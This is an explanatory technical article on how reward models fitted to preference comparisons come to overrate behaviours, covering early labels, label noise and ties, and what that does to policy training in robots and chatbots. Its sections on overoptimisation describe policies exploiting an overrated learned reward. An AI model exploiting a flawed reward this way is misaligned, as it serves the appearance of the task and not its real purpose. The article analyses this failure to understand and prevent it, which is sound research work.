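# Reward overestimation in reward models learned from preferences: causes, measurement and effects on policy training

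## How preferences become rewards, and what it means to overestimate one

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out behaviours, receives a number called a reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. For many tasks nobody can write down a rule for calculating the reward, so engineers learn one from comparisons. They show a person or another program two behaviours, ask which is better, and fit a function, called a reward model, whose scores agree with the answers. Reward overestimation occurs when a reward model scores a behaviour higher than it deserves. Training then pushes the program towards the overrated behaviour just as it would towards a good one.

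### The loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips. They had no reward function for a backflip, but anyone can recognise one on video. The policy, the rule that chooses the robot's next movement from its current observations, acted in the simulator and produced recordings. Software selected pairs of one- to two-second clips from these recordings, and a person marked one clip as better or called the two equal. These judgements are preference labels. If the person declined to compare a pair, the system discarded it. A learning algorithm fitted the reward model to all the labels collected so far, the policy trained to increase the reward it predicted, and the updated policy produced new clips. These processes ran in parallel. After 900 comparisons, which took the researchers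 less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the same loop as four repeated phases: collect trajectories, elicit preferences, infer the reward and optimise the policy. In that paper the loop starts from a random policy, so the earliest labels compare one failed attempt with another.

A chatbot is trained in much the same way, with the prompt in place of the robot's situation and the response in place of its movement. OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), began as a language model that imitated answers written by labellers. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI fitted a reward model to the pairs and trained the chatbot on its scores. OpenAI could repeat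 these two steps with fresh comparisons, but most of the responses it had labellers compare came from the imitation-trained models, and only some came from models already trained on a reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example of such a comparison. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that its knowledge might be out of date, and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. A single label is not enough to determine which of those qualities should be rewarded.

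### What the policy trains on

A robot acts many times in a row, so training aims to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. Algorithms usually discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.37.

Many algorithms also train a critic, a second learned function Q(s, a) that predicts the return from taking action a in state s. Its training target for each step is the reward for that step plus γ times the critic's own prediction for the next step. In preference learning, that reward is the reward model's score (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *STAR*), so an error in the reward model passes directly into the critic.

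InstructGPT's task was shorter, with each episode ending after the chatbot gave one response and received one score. Its training also subtracted a penalty from the reward based on KL divergence, which measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy (usually the model before reward training). The divergence is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the reference picks each of two responses half the time and the new policy always picks the same one, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69. The penalty discourages the policy from seeking reward with text that the reference would be unlikely to produce.

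### From labels to scores

To turn choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for analysing paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the total reward of behaviour A: the sum of the step scores in a robot's segment, or the single score of a chatbot's response. The probability that a labeller prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

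The formula depends only on the reward gap, R(A) − R(B). For a gap of 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the observed labels probable. The standard measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss. Let μ be 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B, and one half for a tie. The loss on one label is

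$$-\mu \log P(A \succ B) - (1 - \mu) \log P(B \succ A)$$

and the algorithm minimises the total over all labels. Suppose the model currently puts A ahead by 1. If the labeller did choose A, the loss is 0.31; if the labeller chose B, it is 1.31. A win for A therefore widens the gap, a win for B narrows or reverses it, and a tie pulls it towards zero. When many labellers compare the same pair and 73% choose A, the loss is smallest at a gap of exactly 1. This is how a frequency of choices becomes an amount of reward, and it is also why one lone label is a poor guide to the amount.

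The formula assumes that people judge a segment only by the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using the example of two clips of a fast car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, the car escapes a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward and the crash has not happened yet, so the first clip has the higher summed reward, but most viewers would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, meaning how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best available ones. Regret predicted the human labels the researchers collected better than summed reward did.

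If they are right, a model that fits sums of rewards to such labels will assign a step some of the reward that comes after it. This is not necessarily harmful. Christiano and colleagues found that robots trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, and they suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually leads to reward later. A learned reward above the simulator's reward at a single step is therefore weak evidence of a harmful error, and it is safer to compare whole behaviours.

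### Why "too high" needs a reference

Adding 3 to the reward of every step raises the total for any 50-step segment by 150. The difference between two such segments stays the same, and so does the predicted preference, so comparing segments of equal length can't show whether the 3 belongs there. Chatbot rewards are even less constrained. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could add a different constant for each prompt and fit the labels equally well.

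The comparisons don't reveal the constant because the segments are equally long. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons between fragments of every length, including comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment, would determine the reward of every possible step. Practical datasets rarely contain such a full range of comparisons.

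If every episode lasts equally long, the constant raises all returns alike and the best policy stays the same. If episode lengths vary, the constant can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues show this with a grid world where an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to every step, the agent gains 1 for each step it stays away, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments for a different reason, which was that ending an episode when the robot falls over already reveals part of the task.

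The scale of reward can be arbitrary too. Many simulated labellers always choose the behaviour with the higher true reward, so multiplying all true rewards by ten would not change their choices. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy Bradley–Terry labels carry more information than error-free ones, because how often a labeller chooses the lower-reward behaviour shows how large the difference in reward is.

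So a raw score of 7 is neither too high nor too low. Overestimation has to mean that the learned gap between a behaviour and some stated reference behaviour exceeds the true gap, with both on one scale (a matter of measurement that needs its own treatment). With R̂ for learned and R for true reward, the overestimation of A relative to B is

$$\left[\hat{R}(A) - \hat{R}(B)\right] - \left[R(A) - R(B)\right]$$

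Here are some invented totals for three Hopper clips.

| Behaviour | True reward | Learned reward | Overestimation relative to hopping | Overestimation relative to the backflip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping on the spot | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Flopping onto its back | −1 | 1 | +2 | +3 |
| Backflip | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Adding 10 to every learned reward would not change the last two columns, but changing the reference would. Hopping can therefore look fairly scored or overrated, depending on what it is compared with. The more serious error is in the flop's reward. Labellers would prefer the flop to hopping 27% of the time, but the reward model predicts 73%. The backflip still has the highest learned reward, so the error doesn't harm a robot that can already do one, but a beginner that can only hop or flop will learn to flop.

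For chatbots, the behaviour before reward training is a convenient reference. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each reward model so that the initial policy's average score is zero, while *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* sets the average score of the labellers' own demonstrations to zero. A score of 2 then means 2 points better than a known standard, which someone can check.

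### Reward, value and optimisation

Reward overestimation is an error in the reward model that exists before any policy is trained on that model. Researchers often conflate it with the related concepts of value overestimation and overoptimisation.

Value overestimation occurs when a critic predicts a higher return than the policy goes on to earn. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) states that Q-learning, a common method of training a critic, overestimates exactly when Q(s, a) exceeds the true value of the policy that always takes the action the critic rates highest. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates causes this error even when the reward is correct. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and the critic independently misjudges each by +1 or −1 with equal chance. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 11 three times out of four and 9 otherwise, which averages 10.5.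 *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) cites a general result by Thrun and Schwartz from 1993 that errors spread evenly between −ε and ε inflate the critic's target by up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1), where γ is the discount factor and m is the number of actions. With ten actions, this upper limit is about 0.8γε.

An inflated reward also raises the predicted return, even when the critic does its job perfectly. Let G be the return the policy earns in true reward, and Ĝ the return of the same behaviour in learned reward. Then

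$$Q - G = (Q - \hat{G}) + (\hat{G} - G)$$

where the first bracket is the critic's error and the second comes from the reward model. The second can grow large from small beginnings. If the reward model overrates each step of flopping by 0.1 relative to hopping, and γ is 0.99, the excess over a long run of flopping approaches 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10.

Bai and colleagues distinguish the two, and note that a critic can overestimate in regions with little data even when the reward model is well calibrated. But they use "reward over-optimization" to describe a reward model that is overconfident about its training labels, which is a fitting problem. *OPRIDE* (2026), a method for learning from fixed datasets, treats overoptimisation of the learned reward as a cause of overestimated values, which then lead to a worse policy. It lowers the discount factor at data points where the value estimates vary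 most, on the assumption that the reward there is inflated. The loose terminology obscures a limitation of this method, which would not correct an inflated reward that produces consistent value estimates.

Overoptimisation can happen when a policy trains on a learned reward, or when a developer uses that reward to select responses. Gao and colleagues use the word for optimising so hard against a learned model that the true objective suffers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define it more precisely as the regime in which raising the learned reward strictly lowers the true reward. In that regime, the reward model must be overrating the later policy relative to the earlier one, because the learned reward rises from one to the other while the true reward falls.

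A reward model can overestimate high-scoring responses without causing overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues consider a learned score equal to the true reward plus independent noise. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, a response that scores 2 above average has an expected true reward only 1 above average, so the model overrates it by 1. Selecting harder for high scores still raises the expected true reward, but by less than the scores indicate. Overoptimisation also doesn't require a critic. Gao and colleagues observed it when they drew many responses and kept the one with the highest learned score, which involves no prediction of future return.

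## The first comparisons: how early labels inflate a reward

Suppose Hopper has only just begun training, and a labeller who compares its flops with its hops prefers the flop five times out of five. Write d for the learned reward gap between flopping and hopping. The loss on the five labels is

$$5 \log(1 + e^{-d})$$

For five wins, the loss is 5 log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the reward gap. It is 1.57 at a gap of 1, 0.24 at a gap of 3 and 0.0002 at a gap of 10. Every increase in the gap lowers the loss, so no finite gap fits the labels best. The same is true after one win, because log(1 + e^(−d)) keeps falling as d grows.

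In practice the gap grows slowly. Gradient descent, the usual fitting method, changes the gap in proportion to the slope of the loss, which flattens as the gap widens. The gap therefore grows roughly with the logarithm of training time, so training for ten times as many steps adds only about 2.3 to it. Its final size depends heavily on when training stops.

A single contrary label would make the gap finite. With five wins and one loss, the best gap is ln 5, or about 1.6. With five wins and one tie, it is ln 11, or about 2.4. But labelling budgets are rarely large enough to show people the same two clips several times, so most pairs have no contrary label. If a reward model ranks every labelled pair as the labeller did, and there are no ties, doubling all its scores always lowers its total loss.

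Inflated scores do harm when some gaps between scores grow much more than others, so that a behaviour with one lucky win scores higher than one with a long record. Doubling every score, by contrast, does not change which policy earns the most reward.

### What limits the gap

Many reward models for robots pass each step's score through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. This limits the gap between two segments' total scores only loosely. Two 50-step segments can still differ by 100, while a gap of 10 already puts the chance of a contrary label at about 1 in 22,000. A bound also doesn't always help. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) tried tanh and an unbounded output on several existing methods. They found that the choice could significantly affect learning, and kept the unbounded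 output for three of the methods.

Bounding the labels can also keep reward estimates finite. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2021) does this by recording each label as a probability that can't reach 0 or 1. It uses a different preference model, but in a Bradley–Terry model, counting a win as 0.95 instead of 1 would make the best-fitting reward gap ln 19, or about 2.9. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) abandons pairwise fitting, citing earlier evidence that Bradley–Terry models can overfit to relative rankings. It scores each step by its cosine similarity to a learned summary of the preferred behaviours, so no score can exceed 1.

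Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of the network's weights. A penalty of 0.05d² on the gap d itself roughly approximates its effect. The loss is then lowest at a gap of about 1.6 after one win, 2.8 after five and 5.2 after a hundred, so the gap grows with the evidence, as it should.

The simplest way to limit this inflation is to stop training early. While developing InstructGPT, OpenAI noticed that a reward model's loss on unseen labels could rise after one pass through the data.

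Limiting the size of a gap does not correct its direction, however. If the only label on a pair favours the worse behaviour, a gap of 1.6 pushes the policy towards that behaviour, just as a gap of 10 does. A smaller gap does help when something else can offset it, such as a KL penalty or better rewards elsewhere in the episode.

### One label against a thousand

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three options whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers answer with the probabilities the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, and options 1 and 3 once.

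The thousand comparisons put the fitted gap between options 1 and 2 within about 0.14 of its true value of 1. Option 1 wins the single comparison with option 3 with probability 0.73, and the fitted gap between them then diverges to plus infinity. If option 3 wins instead, which has probability 0.27, the gap diverges to minus infinity. Option 3 then has the highest learned reward, and a policy trained on that reward chooses option 3, worth 0, over option 1, worth 1. The estimate is also badly wrong when option 1 wins, but that error lowers option 3's reward, so the policy still makes the right choice.

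This reward model had 1,001 labels, so the failure comes from how they were spread across pairs. Zhu and colleagues confirm that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as labels accumulate, provided each pair keeps a fixed share of the comparisons. They then let one pair's share shrink as the dataset grows, so that the pair gets about one comparison regardless of the dataset's size. They prove that, for any dataset of more than 500 labels, the expected loss on fresh comparisons can be arbitrarily large with probability at least 9%. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The rare pair has about a 37% chance of being compared exactly once, and the worse option then has a 27% chance of winning, so the chance of both is about 10%.

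A misleading label becomes more likely as the number of options grows. If ten worthless options are each compared with option 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.73^10, or about 96%. A policy that maximises the learned reward will choose one of those winners. Early training is much like this, with many kinds of behaviour and only one or two labels on each.

Early stopping works well in the three-option case, but it can still overrate option 3 relative to option 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all options start with equal scores, one step of gradient descent separates them in proportion to wins minus losses. When option 3 has won its only comparison, a typical tally is +461 for option 1, +1 for option 3 and −462 for option 2. Option 1 correctly scores highest, but option 3 scores about halfway between the other two, although it is worth no more than option 2.

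The right choice also depends on option 1's long record. No behaviour has such a record after the first few labels of a training run, so counting wins minus losses ranks the lucky early winner first. Zhu and colleagues' own remedy, Iterative Data Smoothing, gradually replaces the labels with the model's predictions, which keeps rarely compared pairs close to a tie.

### Outvoting a lucky start

Further labels can correct a lucky start, but it may take many of them. Suppose that A truly beats B 40% of the time, so the true gap is ln(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41, but A wins the first five comparisons. The table shows the gap that best fits all the labels so far if A wins exactly 40% of the comparisons after the first five.

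| Further labels on A and B | Wins for A | Learned gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 5 | no finite value |
| 10 | 9 of 15 | +0.41 |
| 25 | 15 of 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 25 of 55 | −0.18 |
| 100 | 45 of 105 | −0.29 |
| 500 | 205 of 505 | −0.38 |

A starts with a lead of five wins. Each further label adds one to the lead with probability 0.4 and takes one away with probability 0.6, so the lead shrinks by 0.2 per label on average. It takes an average of 25 labels to erase the lead and 30 to put B ahead for the first time. If a behaviour's true win rate is p, with p below 0.5, a lead of k wins takes k/(1 − 2p) labels to erase on average. A lead of five therefore lasts for 12.5 labels at a win rate of 30% and 50 labels at 45%. The errors that last longest are between behaviours of nearly equal worth, where choosing the wrong one does the least harm.

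If one behaviour in a pair has a 40% chance of winning each comparison, it has only about a 1% chance of winning the first five. But a robot produces many kinds of behaviour, and among 100 such pairs, the chance that at least one starts with five of these wins in a row is about 64%.

Thirty labels is also a lot for one pair. Muslimani and Taylor gave their algorithms 48 labels in total to learn Cartpole-swingup, in which a moving cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Neural networks reduce the problem somewhat, because a label on one flop also changes the scores of similar flops, so the 30 labels needn't show identical clips. But this generalisation also spreads the original error, so five lucky wins for particular flops raise the reward of flopping in general.

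### Does it matter that the labels came first?

If A's five lucky wins had arrived last instead of early, a model fitted from scratch to all the labels would end up with the same gap, apart from randomness in the fitting. This is because the loss is a sum over labels, so their order doesn't affect it. Any effect of timing must therefore come from another part of the loop.

One possible reason that early labels inflate a reward is the behaviour they compare. A robot with a random policy mostly fails, and a teacher who sees clips of these failures "can not convey much meaningful information", according to *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference learning. In *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024), a language model also struggled to tell behaviours apart early in training and gave many false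 labels. It compared written descriptions of two trajectories, then compared them again as a check. Discarding the pairs on which its two answers conflicted worked better than keeping them as ties.

The reward model also has few labels to learn from when the policy starts training. In Muslimani and Taylor's Cartpole experiments, the labeller gave eight labels per session, and the robot took 20,000 steps between sessions. The policy therefore spent its first 20,000 steps after labelling began training on a reward model that had seen only eight comparisons. A run of lucky wins has the most influence at this point because there are too few other comparisons to outweigh it.

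Early trajectories can also receive more labels than later ones. Bewley and Lecue point out that this happens when labelling proceeds at a constant rate, and they propose a schedule to correct it. Suppose each round adds ten trajectories to a pool, and the system then draws ten pairs at random from the whole pool for labelling. Over ten rounds, a trajectory from the first round appears in about 5.9 comparisons on average, and one from the last round in 0.2.

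Repeated fitting adds another imbalance if the reward model keeps its weights between sessions. If the network makes 50 passes over all the labels collected so far after each of five sessions, it trains on the first session's labels 250 times and the last session's 50 times. A network that starts each fit from the previous weights may also reach a different solution from one that starts from scratch, even when both minimise the same loss on the same labels.

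Finally, the policy's reaction to the early labels changes which comparisons come later. A policy that has learned to flop produces clips of flopping. A comparison between two flops says which flop is better and leaves the gap between flopping and hopping almost untouched. If only one new pair in ten sets a flop against a hop, the 30 labels needed to put hopping ahead become 300. (Whether later labelling repairs such an error depends on which clips it covers.)

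Isolating the effect of timing would require giving reward models the same labels on the same clips in different orders, and comparing models that keep their weights with models retrained from scratch. No published experiment appears to have done this. Lee and colleagues come closest by comparing three schedules with the same total number of labels: one spreads them evenly, one starts with a batch twice as large and one starts with a batch half as large. But changing the schedule also changes which behaviours the labeller sees and how many labels the reward model has been trained on when the policy first trains on it. The claim that early preference labels do lasting harm because they are early is therefore an inference, and its best support comes from a related problem in agents.

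### Primacy bias in agents

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. The agents in the study stored their experience in a replay buffer and trained on samples from it. In an extreme test, the researchers had a simulated four-legged robot that was learning to run collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new data points, the robot still hadn't recovered.

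In another test, they trained an agent with nine updates per step instead of the usual one, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with freshly initialised networks. The new agent improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent's data was therefore good enough, but its networks could no longer learn from it.

This result led Nikishin and colleagues to try a remedy, periodically resetting some or all of the agent's network layers to random values while keeping the replay buffer. On a suite of simulated control tasks, resetting raised the average score of Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm, from 501 to 656. (The average leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results.) For DrQ, which learns from images, the score rose from 569 to 762. The confidence intervals for Soft Actor-Critic overlap, at 389–609 without resets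 and 549–753 with them, but the benefit grew with the number of updates per step. At 32 updates, resets more than doubled Soft Actor-Critic's performance.

Resets didn't help on every task. For example, they didn't improve a simulated cheetah that already learned to run well. Emptying the replay buffer at the same time as a reset seriously hurt performance, which fits the explanation that the problem was in the networks rather than the data. Weight decay and dropout, two common protections against overfitting, were not effective substitutes for resets.

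Nikishin and colleagues argue that overfitting to early data is worse in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning because the agent collects its own data. A poor policy gathers poor experience, which makes recovery harder. Preference learning has the same feedback loop, with labeling as an additional step.

But all these agents learned from the simulator's own reward, so the experiments show primacy bias in policies and critics, not in reward models. In one run, DrQ's critic greatly overestimated the value of the agent's actions and the agent earned almost nothing, while the same algorithm with resets learned a near-optimal policy. If someone corrects a reward model midway through training, an agent that has overfitted to its first experiences may keep failing under the corrected reward, and an observer could easily blame the reward model for the failure.

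A closer parallel to a reward model is a world model, a network that learns to predict what happens after each action. Both are trained by supervised learning on a growing dataset, and the agent then trains on their predictions. Qiao, Lyu and Li (2023), in *Mind the Model, Not the Agent*, studied primacy bias in MBPO, an algorithm that trains its policy largely on experience generated by a world model. On the Hopper task, doubling the usual number of world-model updates made little difference, but multiplying it by five or ten clearly reduced performance.

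Resetting the agent made MBPO worse, but resetting part of the world model improved it on three of four tasks when that model received ten times its usual number of updates. The reset models also predicted the stored data more accurately later in training. The evidence for a second algorithm, DreamerV2, is weaker. Its score on 20 control tasks rose only from 762 to 783, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

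Qiao and colleagues also trained a new world model on experience collected by a failed agent, with the same high number of updates, and it made smaller errors than the original had. It is reasonable to expect something similar of reward models, which are often trained with dozens of passes over a few hundred labels. If so, one remedy that takes little compute is to discard the reward model's weights after each labelling session and refit it to all the labels. This would remove whatever the network inherited from earlier fits, but the lucky labels would remain, and the comparisons that a misdirected policy never produced would still be missing.

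### Before the first label

A newly initialised reward model gives different scores to different states. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted these scores for small grid worlds in which an agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The initial rewards peaked at arbitrary squares, and the peaks moved when the random seed changed. A reward model can therefore overrate a behaviour before it is trained on any comparisons.

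The peaks also influence the first labels. An agent trained on the initial reward moves towards its peaks, so a disproportionate share of the first clips comes from there, and Verma and Kambhampati report that many of the early pairs were nearly identical. The agent did significantly better when the random rewards happened to rise towards the goal than when they rose in other directions.

Their remedy is to flatten the reward before labelling starts. The agent explores for 15 episodes, and the reward model then learns to give every visited state the same score, 0.4 in the main experiment. This reduced the variation between runs and improved average performance. Setting all the network's weights to zero also produces a flat reward, but led to poor policies. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two grids, of 7×7 and 15×15 squares, and the results on the smaller grid average only three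 runs. The seed may also matter less in other settings. Nikishin and colleagues found that agents benefited from resets even to the same initial weights, which suggests that the problem came from training rather than from those weights.

Muslimani and Taylor tested a similar method, which they call Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), much more thoroughly. They collect 50,000 steps of behaviour from a random policy and assume that nearly all of it is bad. They label every step with the lowest reward the task allows (zero in their experiments) and train the reward model to predict that label. The agent's replay buffer starts with the same data. The agent then trains briefly and gathers new behaviour, so that the labeller's first comparisons cover something other than the random behaviour. Normal preference learning then begins.

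They added SDP to four preference-learning methods on nine simulated robot tasks. It significantly improved final performance or performance over the whole of training in 23 of the 36 combinations of method and task, and did not significantly worsen either measure in any combination. Each result averages five runs. With 72 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about three or four significant results, so most of the 23 are probably real. The table shows final returns for PEBBLE, a 2021 method that first has the robot explore for variety and then learns from comparisons. The other three methods build on PEBBLE.

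| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 753 |

SDP's improvement in final return on Cheetah-run was not statistically significant, but the robot learned significantly faster. The standard methods received the same random data, so the gain comes from how SDP uses it.

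Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people, 12 of whom worked in AI or machine learning. Seven participants gave 40 labels each on a pendulum task, and 12 gave 48 each on Cartpole-swingup; three people did both. SDP beat PEBBLE on at least one of the two performance measures in each task.

It is less certain why the zero labels work. Muslimani and Taylor attribute this to the head start the reward model gets by learning that bad behaviour deserves low reward. But adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect Bradley–Terry comparisons between segments of equal length, and a new network may well score unvisited states close to zero too, so a label of zero doesn't necessarily put random behaviour below anything else. It does remove the arbitrary peaks from the states that the robot visits first, as Verma and Kambhampati's constant of 0.4 does.

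The follow-up experiments are compatible with both explanations. Replacing the real data with random numbers reduced performance, which suggests that the flattening has to happen on states the robot can reach. Networks with zero weights again did worse than pre-trained ones, but they are hard to train for unrelated reasons. Muslimani and Taylor measured returns but not how far the reward model overrated particular behaviours, so SDP's effect on reward overestimation is unknown.

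SDP depends on the data being bad. Random behaviour earned at most 0.007 per step in Cheetah-run, so labelling it with zero reward was almost correct. SDP still helped in Quadruped-walk, where some random steps earned nearly 1. But it failed when Muslimani and Taylor used data from a fully trained policy, because it had trained the reward model to give good behaviour zero reward.

A reward model can also start from good examples. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) reports that a model that started from one human demonstration needed 10 comparisons to reach an accuracy that, without one, took 30 in a driving task, 35 in a landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. But several low-quality demonstrations made the initial estimate more confident and further from the truth, and later comparisons could then take longer to correct it.

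## Ambiguous and mistaken labels: when they inflate a reward and when they shrink it

A reward model can learn the wrong rewards from human comparisons of Hopper clips in several ways. Two hops may look the same, so the labeller guesses. The labeller may press the wrong key. Someone who enjoys dramatic movement may consistently favour clips where the robot flops. A labeller may also rightly prefer a clip for its landing, while the reward model assigns the reward to the crouch before the jump. These problems don't all change rewards in the same direction, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

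### Random errors narrow the gaps

Suppose A is truly worth 3 more than B, so careful labellers choose A 95.3% of the time. If they press the wrong key 10% of the time, A's share of the wins becomes

$$0.953 \times 0.9 + 0.047 \times 0.1 = 0.862$$

With many labels, the learned gap settles at ln(0.862/0.138), or about 1.83. In general, an error rate of ε turns a choice probability P into ε + (1 − 2ε)P.

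| True gap | Learned gap, 10% errors | Learned gap, 40% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 2.20 | 0.41 |

The behaviours keep their order, but large gaps in reward shrink the most, which can lead a policy to choose wrongly between risky and safe behaviours. Suppose a stunt has an even chance of working, and is worth 5 more than hopping if it works and the same as hopping if it fails. A safe trick is always worth 2 more than hopping, so the stunt is better on average, at 2.5 against 2. If labellers compare each outcome with hopping many times and make 10% random errors, the learned reward relative to hopping is 2.14 for a successful stunt and 1.42 for the trick. The stunt then averages only 1.07, so the policy picks the trick.

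A narrower gap also means that the worse behaviour is overestimated relative to the better one. A flop that is truly worth 5 less than a backflip scores only 2.14 less, so the reward model overrates it by 2.86 relative to the backflip. That error alone won't make a robot flop, because the backflip still scores higher. A worse behaviour scores above a better one, or the better one's lead comes out too large, only when there is another cause: too few labels, a bias towards some visible feature, or a wrong model of how people judge.

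Random errors make small samples more dangerous. With a true gap of 3, an error rate of 10% raises the chance that a lone label favours the worse behaviour from 4.7% to 13.8%. Errors also increase the number of labels needed for a given precision. For two nearly equal behaviours, an error rate of ε multiplies that number by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

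A developer who knows the error rate can build it into the formula and recover the true gap, but a wrong guess at the rate can distort the estimate badly. In the example above, assuming 5% errors gives a gap of 2.2, and assuming 13% gives 4.5. At 14%, the assumed errors alone would give B more wins than it actually has, so the best-fitting gap is infinite.

All these figures assume Bradley–Terry labellers, who often choose the worse behaviour when the difference in true reward is small. Many simulated labellers instead always choose the behaviour with the higher true reward, unless the experimenter flips their answers. If the experimenter flips 10% of answers, the best-fitting reward gap for each pair taken alone is 2.20, however large or small the true difference. This greatly overestimates trivial differences. The labeller's perfect consistency before the flips causes the overestimate,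 and the random flips reduce it.

### Errors that lean one way

Hopping's true reward is 1 higher than flopping's, so fair labellers choose the flop 27% of the time. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, the flop's share rises to 45%, and hopping's learned reward is only 0.19 higher. The errors could instead all favour the flop. If labellers are drawn to its greater movement and give it 40% of the comparisons that hopping should have won, its share rises to 56% and its learned reward is 0.25 higher than hopping's. More labels with the same bias would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

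If every labeller shares the taste, and it adds 2 to the flop's apparent worth, the flop appears to be worth 1 more than hopping. None of these labels looks like an outlier, so checking the comparisons alone cannot reveal the bias.

The B-Pref benchmark includes a simulated "myopic" labeller, who gives more weight to the end of a clip. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained PEBBLE on this labeller's answers. The average return on the Walker task was 763, compared with 877 with an error-free labeller, but on Quadruped it was about 620 with both. Each figure is the average of five runs, which varied widely.

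Agreement rates between labellers are a poor guide to the kind of error in their labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If all pairs were alike, two independent labellers would agree 72.6% of the time when each had an 84% chance of choosing the more popular response. That could mean that one response is clearly better and labellers carelessly choose the worse one 16% of the time, or that the true reward gap is 1.6 and nobody is careless. The Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of 1.6 in both cases, although the true gap is much larger in the first.

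### Ties and near-equal clips

Suppose ten labellers compare A with B. Three choose A, one chooses B and six call it a tie. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives A 6 wins out of 10 and a reward gap of ln(6/4), or 0.41. Dropping the ties leaves three wins to one and a reward gap of ln 3, or 1.10.

The right gap depends on what the six labellers who marked ties meant. If they would have chosen at random when forced to pick, A would have won about six times in ten, so 0.41 is right. If they were in a hurry, and would have split three to one like the others had they looked carefully, 1.10 is right. Dropping ties is riskier when there are few definite answers. With nine ties and one win for A, counting each tie as half a win for each response gives a gap of 0.20, while dropping the ties leaves one win and no losses, which gives no finite gap.

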